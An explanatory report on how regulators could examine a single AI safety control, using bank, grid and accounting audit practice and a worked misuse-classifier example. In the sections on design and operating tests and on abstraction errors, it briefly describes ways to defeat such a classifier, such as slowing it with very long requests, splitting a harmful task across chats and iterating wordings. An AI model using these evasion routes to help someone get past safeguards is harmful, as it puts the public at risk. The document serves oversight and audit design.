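NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes how grid examiners request evidence in two stages. At Level 1, a power company supplies its policies and fills in spreadsheets listing everything the standards cover, including computers, network access points and people with access. The examiners sample items from these lists and, at Level 2, ask for detailed evidence about them, often for particular dates. The company therefore doesn't have to hand over every record,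 and when it fills in the lists, it doesn't know which records the examiners will want.

This method depends on complete lists. *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional bodies, warns that companies commonly leave out relevant equipment, employees or contractors. If an AI developer left one product off its list, the examiners could never select a request from that product. They could look for omissions by comparing the list with billing records, which show who is paying to use the model.

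### The walkthrough and the design test

In a walkthrough, an examiner follows a single case through the process with the people who run it. For the classifier, an engineer might send a harmful request from a test account while the examiner watches it arrive, receive a score, and trigger a block and an alert. The two would then visit the employee who handles the alert. A walkthrough can reveal steps missing from the written description. For example, the examiner might learn that the system lets a request through unscreened if the classifier takes more than two seconds to answer. Because a walkthrough follows only one case, it doesn't show how often the process works.

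Examiners next test the design by asking whether the control would achieve its purpose if it worked exactly as described. The two-second rule is a design weakness because an attacker could send very long requests to slow the classifier down. Examiners would also check whether the classifier covers uploaded images, questions spread over several messages, and every language the model handles. They could run the old and new classifiers on the same set of difficult requests to see whether the replacement introduced gaps.

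Well-designed controls can still fail in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. The company had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it did not fix known software vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. Examiners who had read only the policies might have missed the problem.

### The operating test

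An operating test checks whether the control worked as described over a stated period. Suppose the new classifier went into service on 1 April and customers sent 60 million requests that month. The examiners could divide the developer's claim into four parts and test each one separately.

| Claim | Population | Sample | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons | All such requests from customers in April, apart from those with an approved exemption | 299, chosen at random | No misses |
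| Every request goes through the classifier unless the customer has an approved exemption | All 60 million requests in April | None; examiners compare the total counts | The approved exemptions explain any difference |
| Staff review each alert within 24 hours | All 1,200 alerts in April | 59, chosen at random | No late reviews |
| The version that the examiners tested is the one in service | All servers that run the classifier | None; examiners check every server | All files and settings match |

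The population in the top row is the hardest to assemble. The examiners can't use the classifier's own decisions to identify harmful requests, because any harmful request it missed is logged as harmless. A random sample of all traffic wouldn't work either. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 299 has only about a 3% chance of containing one.

One solution is to search the stored traffic with a different and much more sensitive tool, such as the old classifier set to flag anything remotely suspicious. The examiners would then draw flagged requests at random and have biologists read them until they found 299 that really sought help with a weapon. If one in eight flagged requests is genuine, the biologists would need to read about 2,400. The result would apply only to the kinds of request that the search can find. For example, if both classifiers miss requests in a rare language,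 the test would not detect that failure.

### How many cases are enough

Let *p* be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the examiners choose *n* of these requests at random, the chance that the sample contains no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They can set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

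If 59 cases produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5%. With 299 cases it is about 1%, and it takes almost 3,000 to reach 0.1%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 95% of 299-case samples would contain at least one failure. It doesn't mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the bound.

NERC also uses a 95% confidence level in its standard table of sample sizes, and its handbook gives a sample of 33 as an example. In a large population, finding no failures in 33 cases would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 9%. That might be acceptable for paperwork but is far too high for a control against biological weapons.

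The strict pass criterion can also be unfair to the developer. A classifier that misses 0.5% of harmful requests meets the 99% claim, but it would fail this test 78% of the time, because a sample of 299 would usually include at least one miss. Even a classifier that misses only 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The examiners could reduce this problem by drawing 473 cases and allowing one miss. This gives the same 1% bound, but the classifier with a 0.1% miss rate would fail only about 8% of the time. They must choose the rule before they see the results, because allowing one miss only after finding one in the original 299 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

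Examiners may also choose cases by judgement, as NERC's handbook permits. They might read the requests from the day of the switch, when mistakes were most likely. Such a sample is good for finding faults, but the formula doesn't apply because the examiners didn't select the cases at random.

### Why random sampling fails against attackers

The formula describes the population from which the examiners drew their sample. In April, that population might have been mostly curious or careless people who asked for dangerous information directly, but a determined attacker will look for the rare request that the classifier misses.

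By the same arithmetic, if the classifier misses 1% of differently worded requests, someone who tries 299 wordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for these requests could approach 100% even though the April sample was clean. Gomez and colleagues conclude that assurance about classifiers and similar model-level safeguards decays quickly as attack methods improve. They expect assurance about logging and access controls to last longer, and assurance about governance to last longest.

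Examiners therefore need to add an adversarial test. They could give a skilled team two weeks, several customer accounts and a fixed budget, and ask it to get past the classifier. The report would describe the team's skills and resources, whether it succeeded, and how quickly. This would show how much effort was enough to defeat the classifier, or how much was not enough. It can't produce a percentage bound, because nobody can draw a random sample of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

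Random sampling still suits other parts of the examination. Attackers don't usually control how quickly employees review alerts, so if a random sample of 59 alerts from April included no late reviews, the examiners would have good reason to think that fewer than about 5% of that month's reviews were late.

### Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

A developer could give the examiners a different classifier from the one its customers use without intending to mislead them. The developer may have updated the file since the engineers' tests, or it may be releasing a new version gradually, so that some customers get the new version before others. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one component in isolation.

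Examiners can compare the files by their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If the hash of the tested classifier matches the hash on every server, the files are almost certainly identical. Examiners must also compare the settings, because the same file can behave very differently if someone has changed the score at which it blocks a request. They then have to check the route that requests take, because the classifier can't block requests from a customer whose traffic bypasses it.

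Examiners could check that the test copy matches the live service by sending known harmful requests through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't recognise as the examiners'. If the live service lets through requests that the test copy blocked, the two differ in some way. The examiners should also include the test copy's hashes and settings in their report. If the developer changes the classifier again in June, anyone with access to both sets of records can see that the May result no longer covers the system in service.

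### Catching a temporary lapse

A classifier may work on the day of the examination but not during the rest of the year. Suppose that the developer has it switched off for 30 days, and that examiners can see only what is happening on the day they visit. One visit on a random day has a 30 in 365 chance of falling within the lapse. With four independent random visits in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

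1 − (1 − 30/365)⁴ ≈ 29%

The examiners would therefore miss the lapse about 71% of the time. Choosing one random day in each quarter would raise the chance of catching it only slightly, to between 30% and 33%. To reach 95%, they would need 35 random visits a year. Shorter lapses are much harder to catch, and four visits have only about a 7% chance of finding one that lasts a week.

Reliable logs change this by letting examiners check past days as well as the day of the visit. If the logs go back a full year, a single annual visit could reveal the 30-day lapse whenever it happened. If the developer keeps them for 90 days, four evenly spaced visits would cover nearly all of the year, and four visits on random days would have about an 80% chance of finding the lapse. That chance would be lower for a lapse near the end of the year, because some of the days when the logs could reveal it would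 fall after the year's final visit.

The design should therefore take into account how long the organisation keeps its logs. NERC's handbook notes that some grid standards require companies to keep very large sets of data for only 90 days, which limits how far back examiners can sample. A regulator that planned to visit AI developers once a year would need to require them to keep logs for longer, or collect copies between visits.

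The examiners must also test the logs. If the classifier logs only the requests it screens, a customer whose traffic bypasses it will not appear in the logs. The examiners can find this gap by comparing the number of log entries with the number of requests that entered the system. They can also send test requests on dates that only they know and later check whether each one was logged. The logs should be kept in a system that the classifier's engineers cannot edit, because otherwise someone could delete evidence of a lapse before the examiners arrive.

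### Should examiners announce a visit?

The bank and grid procedures all give notice, but the amount varies. OCC examiners sent their request letter at least three weeks ahead. ReliabilityFirst notifies power companies of a full cybersecurity audit 90 days in advance. It then gives them 10 business days to fill in their lists and takes up to another 10 to choose the samples.

NPCC does not publish a schedule of its spot checks, so companies can't know long in advance when one is coming. Once it decides to hold one, it sends the company a letter with the reason, the scope, the names and biographies of the team, and a deadline at least 20 days away. The company can object to a team member.

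Advance notice allows the company to have the right engineers present and keeps the examiners from wasting the first week waiting for documents and passwords. It may also lead the company to find its own mistakes. If a power company discovers a possible violation while gathering evidence, NPCC encourages it to report the violation immediately and start correcting it.

The disadvantage of three weeks' notice is that a developer could use it to read a backlog of alerts or restore a disabled classifier, which could take only minutes. An unannounced visit would show the system as it normally runs. But examiners would need a right of entry, which the EU's AI Act does not expressly give the AI Office, and the developer would need staff who could give them secure access at short notice. None of these bank or grid procedures measures how much more an unannounced visit would find, so the choice depends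 mainly on what the developer could change after receiving notice.

For the classifier, a mixture of announced and unannounced steps would probably work best. The regulator could announce the interviews and document requests three weeks ahead but, if it has the access, record the live settings on every server before sending the letter. It would not reveal which days or logged requests it planned to sample. Advance notice does little harm to the review of April's logs, provided that nobody at the developer can alter them.

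### From draft findings to the report

Examiners should share their conclusions with the company before making them final. The OCC told its examiners to discuss preliminary findings with managers during the work, so that managers could supply missing information and clear up misunderstandings. At the exit meeting, examiners ranked the problems by importance and asked for a commitment to correct the material ones. They then gave management a draft of the conclusions to check for accuracy. NPCC allows 10 business days for comments on its draft. Brundage and colleagues also recommend letting companies correct factual errors, with safeguards against improper pressure on the conclusions.

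Suppose the classifier blocked all 299 sampled requests and staff reviewed all 59 alerts on time. The examiners then compared the counts and found that only 58.8 million of April's 60 million requests had gone through the classifier. Approved exemptions explained 900,000 of the missing requests. The other 300,000 came from one customer, whom an engineer had exempted without approval during testing.

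This shows why the examiners needed more than a sample. The customer accounted for about one in 200 of the requests that the classifier should have screened. If harmful requests were as common from this customer as from others, a random sample of 299 had roughly a one-in-five chance of including none from this customer. With the full count, the examiners were certain to find the gap.

If the draft finding said that the customer was still exempt, the developer could respond with a record showing that it had ended the exemption on 24 April. The examiners would check this against the server settings and correct the draft, but they would keep the finding because an engineer had been able to exempt a customer without anyone else's approval. If the two sides still disagreed about the finding's importance, the report could include the developer's explanation next to the examiners' conclusion. OCC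 examiners similarly had to understand the reason for any remaining disagreement and record it.

The form of the report depends on what the examiners find. The Federal Reserve required a formal written report to a bank's management or board if a targeted examination revealed significant weaknesses or led to a lower rating. In other cases, its regional banks could choose between a formal report and a supervisory letter. NPCC sends its final report to the company and, in the United States, to NERC, but does not produce a public version.

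For the classifier, the report would give the version and settings, the dates, the four claims, the size of each sample and the result of each test. It would describe the adversarial test separately and state that the examiners had not looked at protection against theft. It would also set out the finding about the unauthorised exemption and the correction the developer had agreed to make, so that the regulator could verify the correction before closing the finding.

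## What can a limited-scope finding attest to?

In the running example, the examiners found that the classifier blocked all 299 sampled requests and staff reviewed all 59 sampled alerts on time, but an engineer had let one customer bypass the classifier without approval. How far anyone can rely on these results depends on how thoroughly the examiners tested each claim, how much of the developer they did not examine, and what has changed since. Accountants must state similar limits whenever they report on a company, and their standards define exactly what a reviewer's conclusion means.

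### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets general rules for assurance work on subjects other than past financial results, such as compliance with a law, and allows two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, reviewers must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low" level. They must evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and confirm that the controls are in place, which takes more than questioning staff. If they plan to rely on the controls, they must also test whether the controls work. They then give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the classifier blocked at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons in April."

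Limited assurance allows a higher risk of error. Reviewers may sample fewer items, depend more on interviews and summary data, and do little or no testing of controls. They state their conclusion in the negative: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the classifier blocked fewer than 99% of these requests." This conclusion is weaker because reviewers who look at less are less likely to notice a problem. But if something suggests that the claim is seriously wrong, they must investigate until they can decide whether it is.

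Limited assurance can range from slightly more than a trivial increase in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB considers the level hard to quantify, so it requires reviewers to summarise their work and warn readers that the review gave substantially less assurance than a fuller one would have. Even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, because reviewers test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The sample of 299 requests gives a numerical bound, but the examiners still have to judge whether their search for harmful requests was good enough.

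The IAASB has kept both levels in ISSA 5000, its newer standard for sustainability reports. It has published a separate extract of about 193 pages for each level, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, a client and an accountant agree on a list of checks. The accountant performs them and reports the results without giving an opinion or any other overall conclusion, and readers decide for themselves what the results mean. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) sets the rules for these engagements. According to the IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors all ask for such reports.

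In one of the standard's example reports, a regulator has commissioned work on an organisation it oversees. The accountant lists every contract above $25,000 from a given year and checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for each. Another accountant who followed the same steps should get equivalent results. A similar report on the classifier might read: "We chose 59 of April's 1,200 alerts at random and compared the time of each alert with the time of its review. Staff reviewed all 59 within 24 hours."

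The accountant must state that further procedures might have revealed other matters, and must not claim that the agreed steps were the right ones. The IAASB also cautions against phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify" because readers may take them for an assurance conclusion.

### Where a targeted examination fits

A targeted examination most resembles an assurance engagement on one narrow subject. Examiners choose the tests needed to answer the question, add others if something looks wrong, and reach a conclusion about the control. In the example, the traffic counts didn't match, and the examiners traced the missing requests to an unauthorised exemption. An accountant working from an agreed list of tests would have reported the mismatch but would have needed the client's agreement to add steps to investigate it. If a regulator gives an outside expert a fixed list of tests and makes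 the judgement itself, the expert's work is closer to agreed-upon procedures.

The IAASB also allows reviewers to examine one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist for that aspect but not for the whole, though their report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. This situation is common in AI safety. Brundage and colleagues note that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet exist for auditing frontier systems. Examiners can compare a classifier's performance with a 99% target, but they have no comparable standard for judging whether a developer is "safe". Offering only limited assurance wouldn't help, because the IAASB requires suitable criteria for both limited and reasonable assurance.

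Narrow scope and low assurance are different things. Examiners could obtain reasonable assurance about the classifier by spending three months on it, while another team could interview staff throughout the company for just as long and obtain only limited assurance about anything.

A single report can also contain conclusions at different levels of assurance. The examiners could give reasonable assurance about how much traffic bypassed the classifier, because they compared the full counts for April. They might give only limited assurance about the classifier's resistance to attackers, because one team working for two weeks would leave many methods untried.

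### A proposed scale for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, though no developer has to use them. The levels differ partly in how much auditors can see. With "black-box" access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. "Gray-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internals, and "white-box" access lets them examine the whole system.

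| Level | Duration | Access | Sample conclusion | Stated blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks, up to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with some internal information about it | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
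| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, log samples and interviews across several teams | Auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate for one deployment | Problems in systems or processes outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Auditors can see all major training runs and deployments, and computing records show no secret run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware from suppliers |
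| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, full access for several audit teams, and short-notice inspections | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ most in how they treat deception. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness, but they largely assume that the company isn't trying to fool them. At AAL-3, they should catch most concealment. AAL-4, which is modeled on arms-control treaty verification, should work even against a company with the money and motive to cheat.

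In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and it marked both dates as uncertain. Its cost estimates, also very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for either AAL-3 or AAL-4. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

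The AAL scale doesn't fit a targeted examination well, because each higher level covers more of the company and in more depth. Examiners with the classifier's full code and a year of its logs might know as much about it as an AAL-3 auditor would but nothing about the developer's other controls, so labelling their report "AAL-3" would mislead readers. The report would be clearer if it stated its scope and level of assurance separately, as the IAASB requires.

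### Four ways to go wrong from part to whole

A finding can be correct about a control and still lead readers to a wrong conclusion about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms of it.

"Portfolio blindness" comes from examining only the most visible system. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models, including research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The classifier might work well on the public chatbot while a partner preview has no classifier. If the report covers only the chatbot, a reader could easily assume that the same protection applies everywhere.

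Configuration drift is a change that makes a deployed system differ from the version the examiners reviewed. It can happen without any change to the model. An engineer might relax the classifier's blocking threshold, connect the model to a new tool, or send some customers' requests through a cheaper filter at busy times. Any of these could make the May result a poor guide to the system in June.

A system can be unsafe even when every component works as described. Suppose the classifier correctly blocks any message that asks for a complete method of making a toxin. An attacker could still split the task into twenty harmless-looking questions, ask them in separate chats, and combine the answers. An examiner who tests only the model can also overestimate the risk, since strong controls may keep it low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

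Examiners can also check the wrong security boundary. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and a good classifier but store the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any classifier. At least two frontier companies have reportedly had AI research secrets stolen, and more cases are suspected.

They conclude that auditors need to look at the whole company to be confident about its risks. They still accept audits of single components if the auditors explain how the component fits into the larger picture. In a targeted examination, examiners could test the classifier together with the model it protects and list the other products they didn't test.

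### A worked example with ten controls

A clean result on one control can reveal little about the others. Suppose a developer has ten controls, each with an independent 20% chance of being deficient. Examiners test only the classifier, using methods that detect 70% of deficiencies and produce no false positives.

If they find nothing wrong, either the classifier is sound, which had an 80% chance, or it is deficient and they missed the problem, which had a 6% chance (20% × 30%). The chance that the classifier is deficient after a clean result is therefore:

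0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80) ≈ 7%

The examination has cut the chance of a deficient classifier from 20% to 7%. But the examiners have learned nothing about the other nine controls, and the chance that at least one of those is deficient is still:

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%

The chance of at least one deficiency across all ten controls has fallen only from 89.3% to 87.5%. Even a perfect examination of the classifier would leave it at 87%.

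Testing all ten controls helps much more, but if the examiners used the same methods on every control and found no problems, there would still be a 51% chance that at least one was deficient. To get that below 10%, they would need methods that detect about 96% of deficiencies. Examiners directly influence only the chance of missing a problem that exists, which the IAASB calls "detection risk". The initial 20% chance that a control is deficient depends on how error-prone the control is and how well the developer catches its own mistakes.

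Real controls are rarely independent, because the same managers may be responsible for several of them. Suppose instead that half of all developers are careful, with a 5% chance of a deficiency in each control, and half are careless, with a 35% chance. The average is still 20%. A clean result on the classifier is now weak evidence that the developer is careful, and it lowers the chance of at least one deficiency among the other nine controls from 67% to 62%. If the examiners find a deficiency in the classifier, that chance rises to 90%. On these numbers, the regulator has good reason to look further after a bad result but little reason to be reassured by a good one.

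### Wording a conclusion

Good wording keeps readers from extending a result beyond what the examiners tested. The table's left column overstates the running example's results, and the right column states them accurately. The attack result is an added assumption.

| Too broad | Better |
|---|---|
| The developer has effective safeguards against biological weapons. | The classifier blocked all 299 requests for help with biological weapons that we chose at random from those our search identified in April's traffic. This supports a miss rate of no more than about 1% for such requests. We did not examine protection against theft of the model. |
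| Staff respond properly to alerts. | We sampled 59 of April's alerts at random, and staff had reviewed all of them within 24 hours. We did not assess whether they made the right decisions. |
| Attackers cannot get past the classifier. | A team of four specialists, working for two weeks in May with ten customer accounts, did not get past the version in service. |
| The developer follows its safety framework, with one minor exception. | The developer broke its rule that a manager must approve every exemption. As a result, 300,000 requests from one customer went unscreened in April. We did not test compliance with the rest of the framework. |

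All the better-worded findings give specific results and specify the period or version they apply to. They also leave out words such as "effective" and "properly", which readers could interpret in different ways.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. It should also list anything the auditors left out and explain why. The reason matters because the regulator may have chosen not to examine weight security, which is an ordinary decision about scope, or the developer may have refused to provide the records, which readers should know.

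When reviewers can't get enough evidence, the IAASB doesn't let them give a clean conclusion. They must qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement. If the developer had deleted half of April's logs, for example, the examiners might conclude that the classifier met its target "except for" the period they couldn't check. If nearly all the logs were missing, they would have to state that they couldn't reach a conclusion.

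### When a conclusion expires

Even an accurate conclusion about how a control worked in April becomes weaker evidence of how it works now as time passes. The IAASB requires reviewers to consider relevant events up to the date of their report, and to respond if they later learn of facts that might have changed it. It doesn't require them to carry out further tests after that date, so a report that hasn't been withdrawn may describe a control that nobody has checked since.

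Brundage and colleagues want conclusions about AI developers to lapse automatically. One method is an expiry date. Another is "live certification", in which up-to-date records show whether the assumptions behind a conclusion still hold. A material change leads to a warning or a lower rating until auditors review the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the certificate's requirements.

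A fixed expiry date isn't enough for software that changes often. If a developer has a 10% chance of replacing its classifier in any given month, a one-year certificate has only a 28% chance of describing the system in service when it expires. After seven months, the developer will more likely than not have replaced the classifier at least once.

Expiry on change isn't enough either, because attackers can find new methods while the classifier stays the same. The examiners could therefore combine several conditions. Their conclusion might lapse after six months, or sooner if any of these things happened:

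- The developer changes the classifier's version, its blocking threshold or the route that requests take.
- The developer puts a more capable model behind the classifier.
- Someone discovers a new attack that gets past it.

These rules could discourage useful changes. If any update voided the result, a developer might delay fixing a weakness in its classifier to keep its certificate valid. It would be better to mark the conclusion as under review and quickly test the new version. Brundage and colleagues also caution auditors against overreacting to changes. They expect some changes in AI behaviour to be subtle or gradual, and a regulator could miss these if it tracked only version numbers.

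### Will readers mistake a narrow result for general approval?

Critics could object that careful wording won't help because most people will never read it. A developer could advertise that its classifier "passed a government safety examination", and many customers would take this to mean that the whole company was safe. Financial auditing lends some support to this worry, since many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors have a more modest task. Brundage and colleagues say this "expectations gap" has persisted despite major reforms. They also warn that narrow scopes can let organisations formally keep their commitments while leaving critical risks unexamined.

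The accounting standards include some protections against misreading. The IAASB suggests that an accountant who has checked only a company's inventory and unpaid customer bills can state that the report doesn't extend to the financial statements as a whole. The accountant can also restrict who may use or receive the report if outsiders are likely to misunderstand it. If a law prescribes wording that could mislead readers in a way no added explanation would fix, an assurance reviewer must turn the work down unless legally required to do it.

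Defenders of narrow reviews can also argue that a broad but shallow review may be even more misleading. In the ten-control example, suppose the examiners split their effort equally among all the controls, reducing their chance of detecting a deficiency in each from 70% to 7%. If they found nothing, each control would still have a 19% chance of being deficient, barely below the original 20%. The chance of at least one deficiency would be 87.6%, almost the same as after examining only the classifier in depth. The examiners could truthfully report that they had covered all ten controls, even though the regulator would have no strong evidence about any of them.

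This comparison assumes that detection rises in proportion to effort. But a quick look may be enough to find an obvious fault, such as a control that nobody has switched on. A broad review would then find more problems for the same effort. A narrow examination is most useful when the regulator already has a reason to suspect one control, or when the likely faults are hard to find.

The risk of misreading also depends on who uses the result. A regulator that asked whether the new classifier works should know that the answer doesn't cover weight security. But customers and investors may see only the developer's summary, and the history of financial auditing suggests that a disclaimer in the full report won't keep them from misreading the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A regulator could go further by writing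 the summary itself, putting the exclusions and expiry conditions next to the result, and requiring the developer to include them whenever it publicly cites the examination.

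## What happens after an examiner names a concern?

The examiners in the running example reported one deficiency. An engineer had exempted a customer from the misuse classifier without approval, so 300,000 requests went unscreened in April. To prevent another unapproved exemption, someone still has to decide how serious the problem is, make a named person responsible for correcting it, set a deadline and check that the correction works. American bank supervisors have detailed rules for these steps, but the process can still fail. They had recorded dozens of problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023.

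### Grading the finding

Bank examiners can raise a problem at several levels. The mildest is a supervisory observation, an informal comment that the bank may ignore. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a written finding that goes to the bank's board and that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve also issues matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs) for more urgent problems. Enforcement actions, which can include public orders, rank above all of these.

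Under the OCC's examiner manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an MRA can rest on either of two grounds. The first is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or creates a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The second is a "substantive" violation of banking law, such as one that forms a pattern or involves self-dealing by insiders.

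An AI regulator couldn't copy the financial test, because a failed safety control may cost the developer nothing. The exempt customer, for example, paid for its requests like any other customer, and the danger was to people outside the company. The regulator would need to grade a finding by how much the failure could harm the public, how long it lasted, how much traffic it affected, and whether another control would have stopped a dangerous request.

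The exemption weakened a control against biological weapons, which is a reason to grade the finding as more serious. But it affected only one customer and ended on 24 April, so the examiners might reasonably treat it as an ordinary MRA. If the customer had still been exempt when they arrived, the finding would have required immediate attention.

### Cause, owner and deadline

OCC examiners describe each MRA under five headings, which the agency calls the "Five Cs". The table applies them to the exemption.

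| Heading | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Concern | An engineer exempted a customer from screening without the manager's approval that the developer's own rule requires. |
| Cause | The settings tool accepts an exemption from any engineer, and nobody compares the exemptions with the approvals. |
| Consequence | 300,000 requests went unscreened in April, and any engineer could exempt another customer. |
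| Corrective action | Prevent unapproved exemptions, and search the past year's logs for others. |
| Commitment | The head of safeguards engineering will finish the log search by 30 June and the change to the tool by 31 July. |

The OCC limits each matter requiring attention (MRA) to one concern. If the cause isn't apparent, examiners must tell the bank's managers to find it. Examiners specify what the bank must fix without detailing how, and they avoid phrases such as "we recommend", which would make the correction sound optional. If managers can't commit to a correction during the examination, they have 30 days after receiving the written finding to do so.

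A search of past records can be expensive, so the OCC lets examiners demand one only in serious cases, such as a likely pattern of violations, and only with a senior official's approval. The log search in the table would cost little if the developer had kept its logs, and it might show that the engineer's exemption was one of many.

Examiners normally check progress every quarter. Once the bank has made the correction, the finding is "pending validation" until someone confirms that the correction works. If the bank misses its deadline or the correction proves ineffective, the finding becomes "past due". A bank that wants more time must ask in writing before the deadline, and the OCC must record its reasons if it agrees.

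### A rewritten policy or a working control

The developer could respond to the finding by writing a clearer policy on exemptions, but that would leave the settings tool just as easy to misuse. The developer already had a rule requiring a manager's approval, and the engineer broke it. An examiner could confirm in an afternoon that the new policy exists and that every engineer has signed it, but that would be enough only if the original problem had been a missing policy.

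A stricter regulator would close the finding only after the control had worked for a stated period. The developer would change the tool to reject any exemption that lacks a manager's approval. For the next three months, the examiners would compare the approved exemptions with the live settings and with the number of requests that bypassed the classifier.

The right period depends on how often the failure used to occur. Suppose engineers made unapproved exemptions at random, about once every three months on average. Even if the developer had fixed nothing, the chance of a month without one would be:

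*e*^(−1/3) ≈ 72%

A quiet month would therefore be weak evidence of a repair. If nothing had been fixed, the examiners would have to wait about nine months for the chance of an entirely quiet period to fall to 5%. It would be quicker to have several engineers try to create unapproved exemptions and see whether the tool rejects them.

Examiners need different evidence when the concern is a classifier that misses harmful requests. Suppose an outside researcher shows in August that the classifier misses 40% of Swahili requests for help with biological weapons. The examiners missed this in May because their search tool was also poor at Swahili. The developer now writes a policy of testing the classifier in every supported language and retrains it.

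The policy might prevent similar gaps in future, but it doesn't show that the new classifier works in Swahili. The examiners need new requests to test that, because the engineers may have used the ones the old version missed in the retraining. If customers send about 60 such requests a month, it would take five months to collect the 299 needed to support a claim that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. Swahili-speaking biologists could write 299 realistic requests within weeks, though real customers might phrase theirs differently. The regulator could use the biologists' requests to decide whether the classifier is ready for service, and the customers' requests to decide whether to close the finding.

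The OCC takes a middle position. Its examiners must confirm that a correction is in place and effective, so they cannot close most findings on the basis of a policy alone. But they must not delay closure to see whether the correction lasts. If the problem returns within three years, they can issue a "repeat" MRA.

### From a finding to an order

The OCC usually gives a bank a chance to correct a problem before escalating, and it aims for the least intervention that will work. Its *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes the main steps. If a bank doesn't correct a financially material MRA in time, the OCC may seek a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that it generally keeps confidential. The next step is usually a cease-and-desist order, which the OCC publishes and can enforce in federal court. Violating the order can lead to fines, and a wilful violation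 can justify putting the bank into receivership. In urgent cases the OCC can skip the earlier steps.

The OCC also sets deadlines for its own staff. Whenever possible, they should present a proposed enforcement action to the bank within 180 days of the start of the examination that led to it. They must make their first check of the bank's compliance within 90 days of clearing its action plan, or within 120 days of the action itself if it requires no plan. They end the action once the bank has met the action's essential requirements, even if minor ones remain.

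In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC state that failure to correct a matter requiring attention (MRA) is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for a cease-and-desist order. To use that ground, supervisors must show that the underlying problem has materially harmed the bank or is likely to harm it or the deposit insurance fund. An AI regulator with a similar rule would have to prove its case again when a developer ignored a finding. A law could avoid this by making failure to correct a serious finding a violation in itself and giving the developer a right to appeal.

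### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of this money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its managers also removed the bank's hedges, which would have offset some of the losses, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). On 9 and 10 March 2023, depositors lost confidence and tried to withdraw more than the bank could pay.

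Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had conducted several targeted reviews in the previous two years.

| Subject | When examiners reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | August 2021 | Practices generally met expectations, with some MRAs |
| Liquidity management | November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in every area reviewed: two MRIAs and four MRAs |
| Capital planning | August 2022, on a review from September 2021 | The bank had practices to maintain sufficient capital |
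| Governance and risk management | May 2022 | Three MRIAs, on the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit |
| Internal audit | December 2022 | More problems with the design and effectiveness of internal audit |

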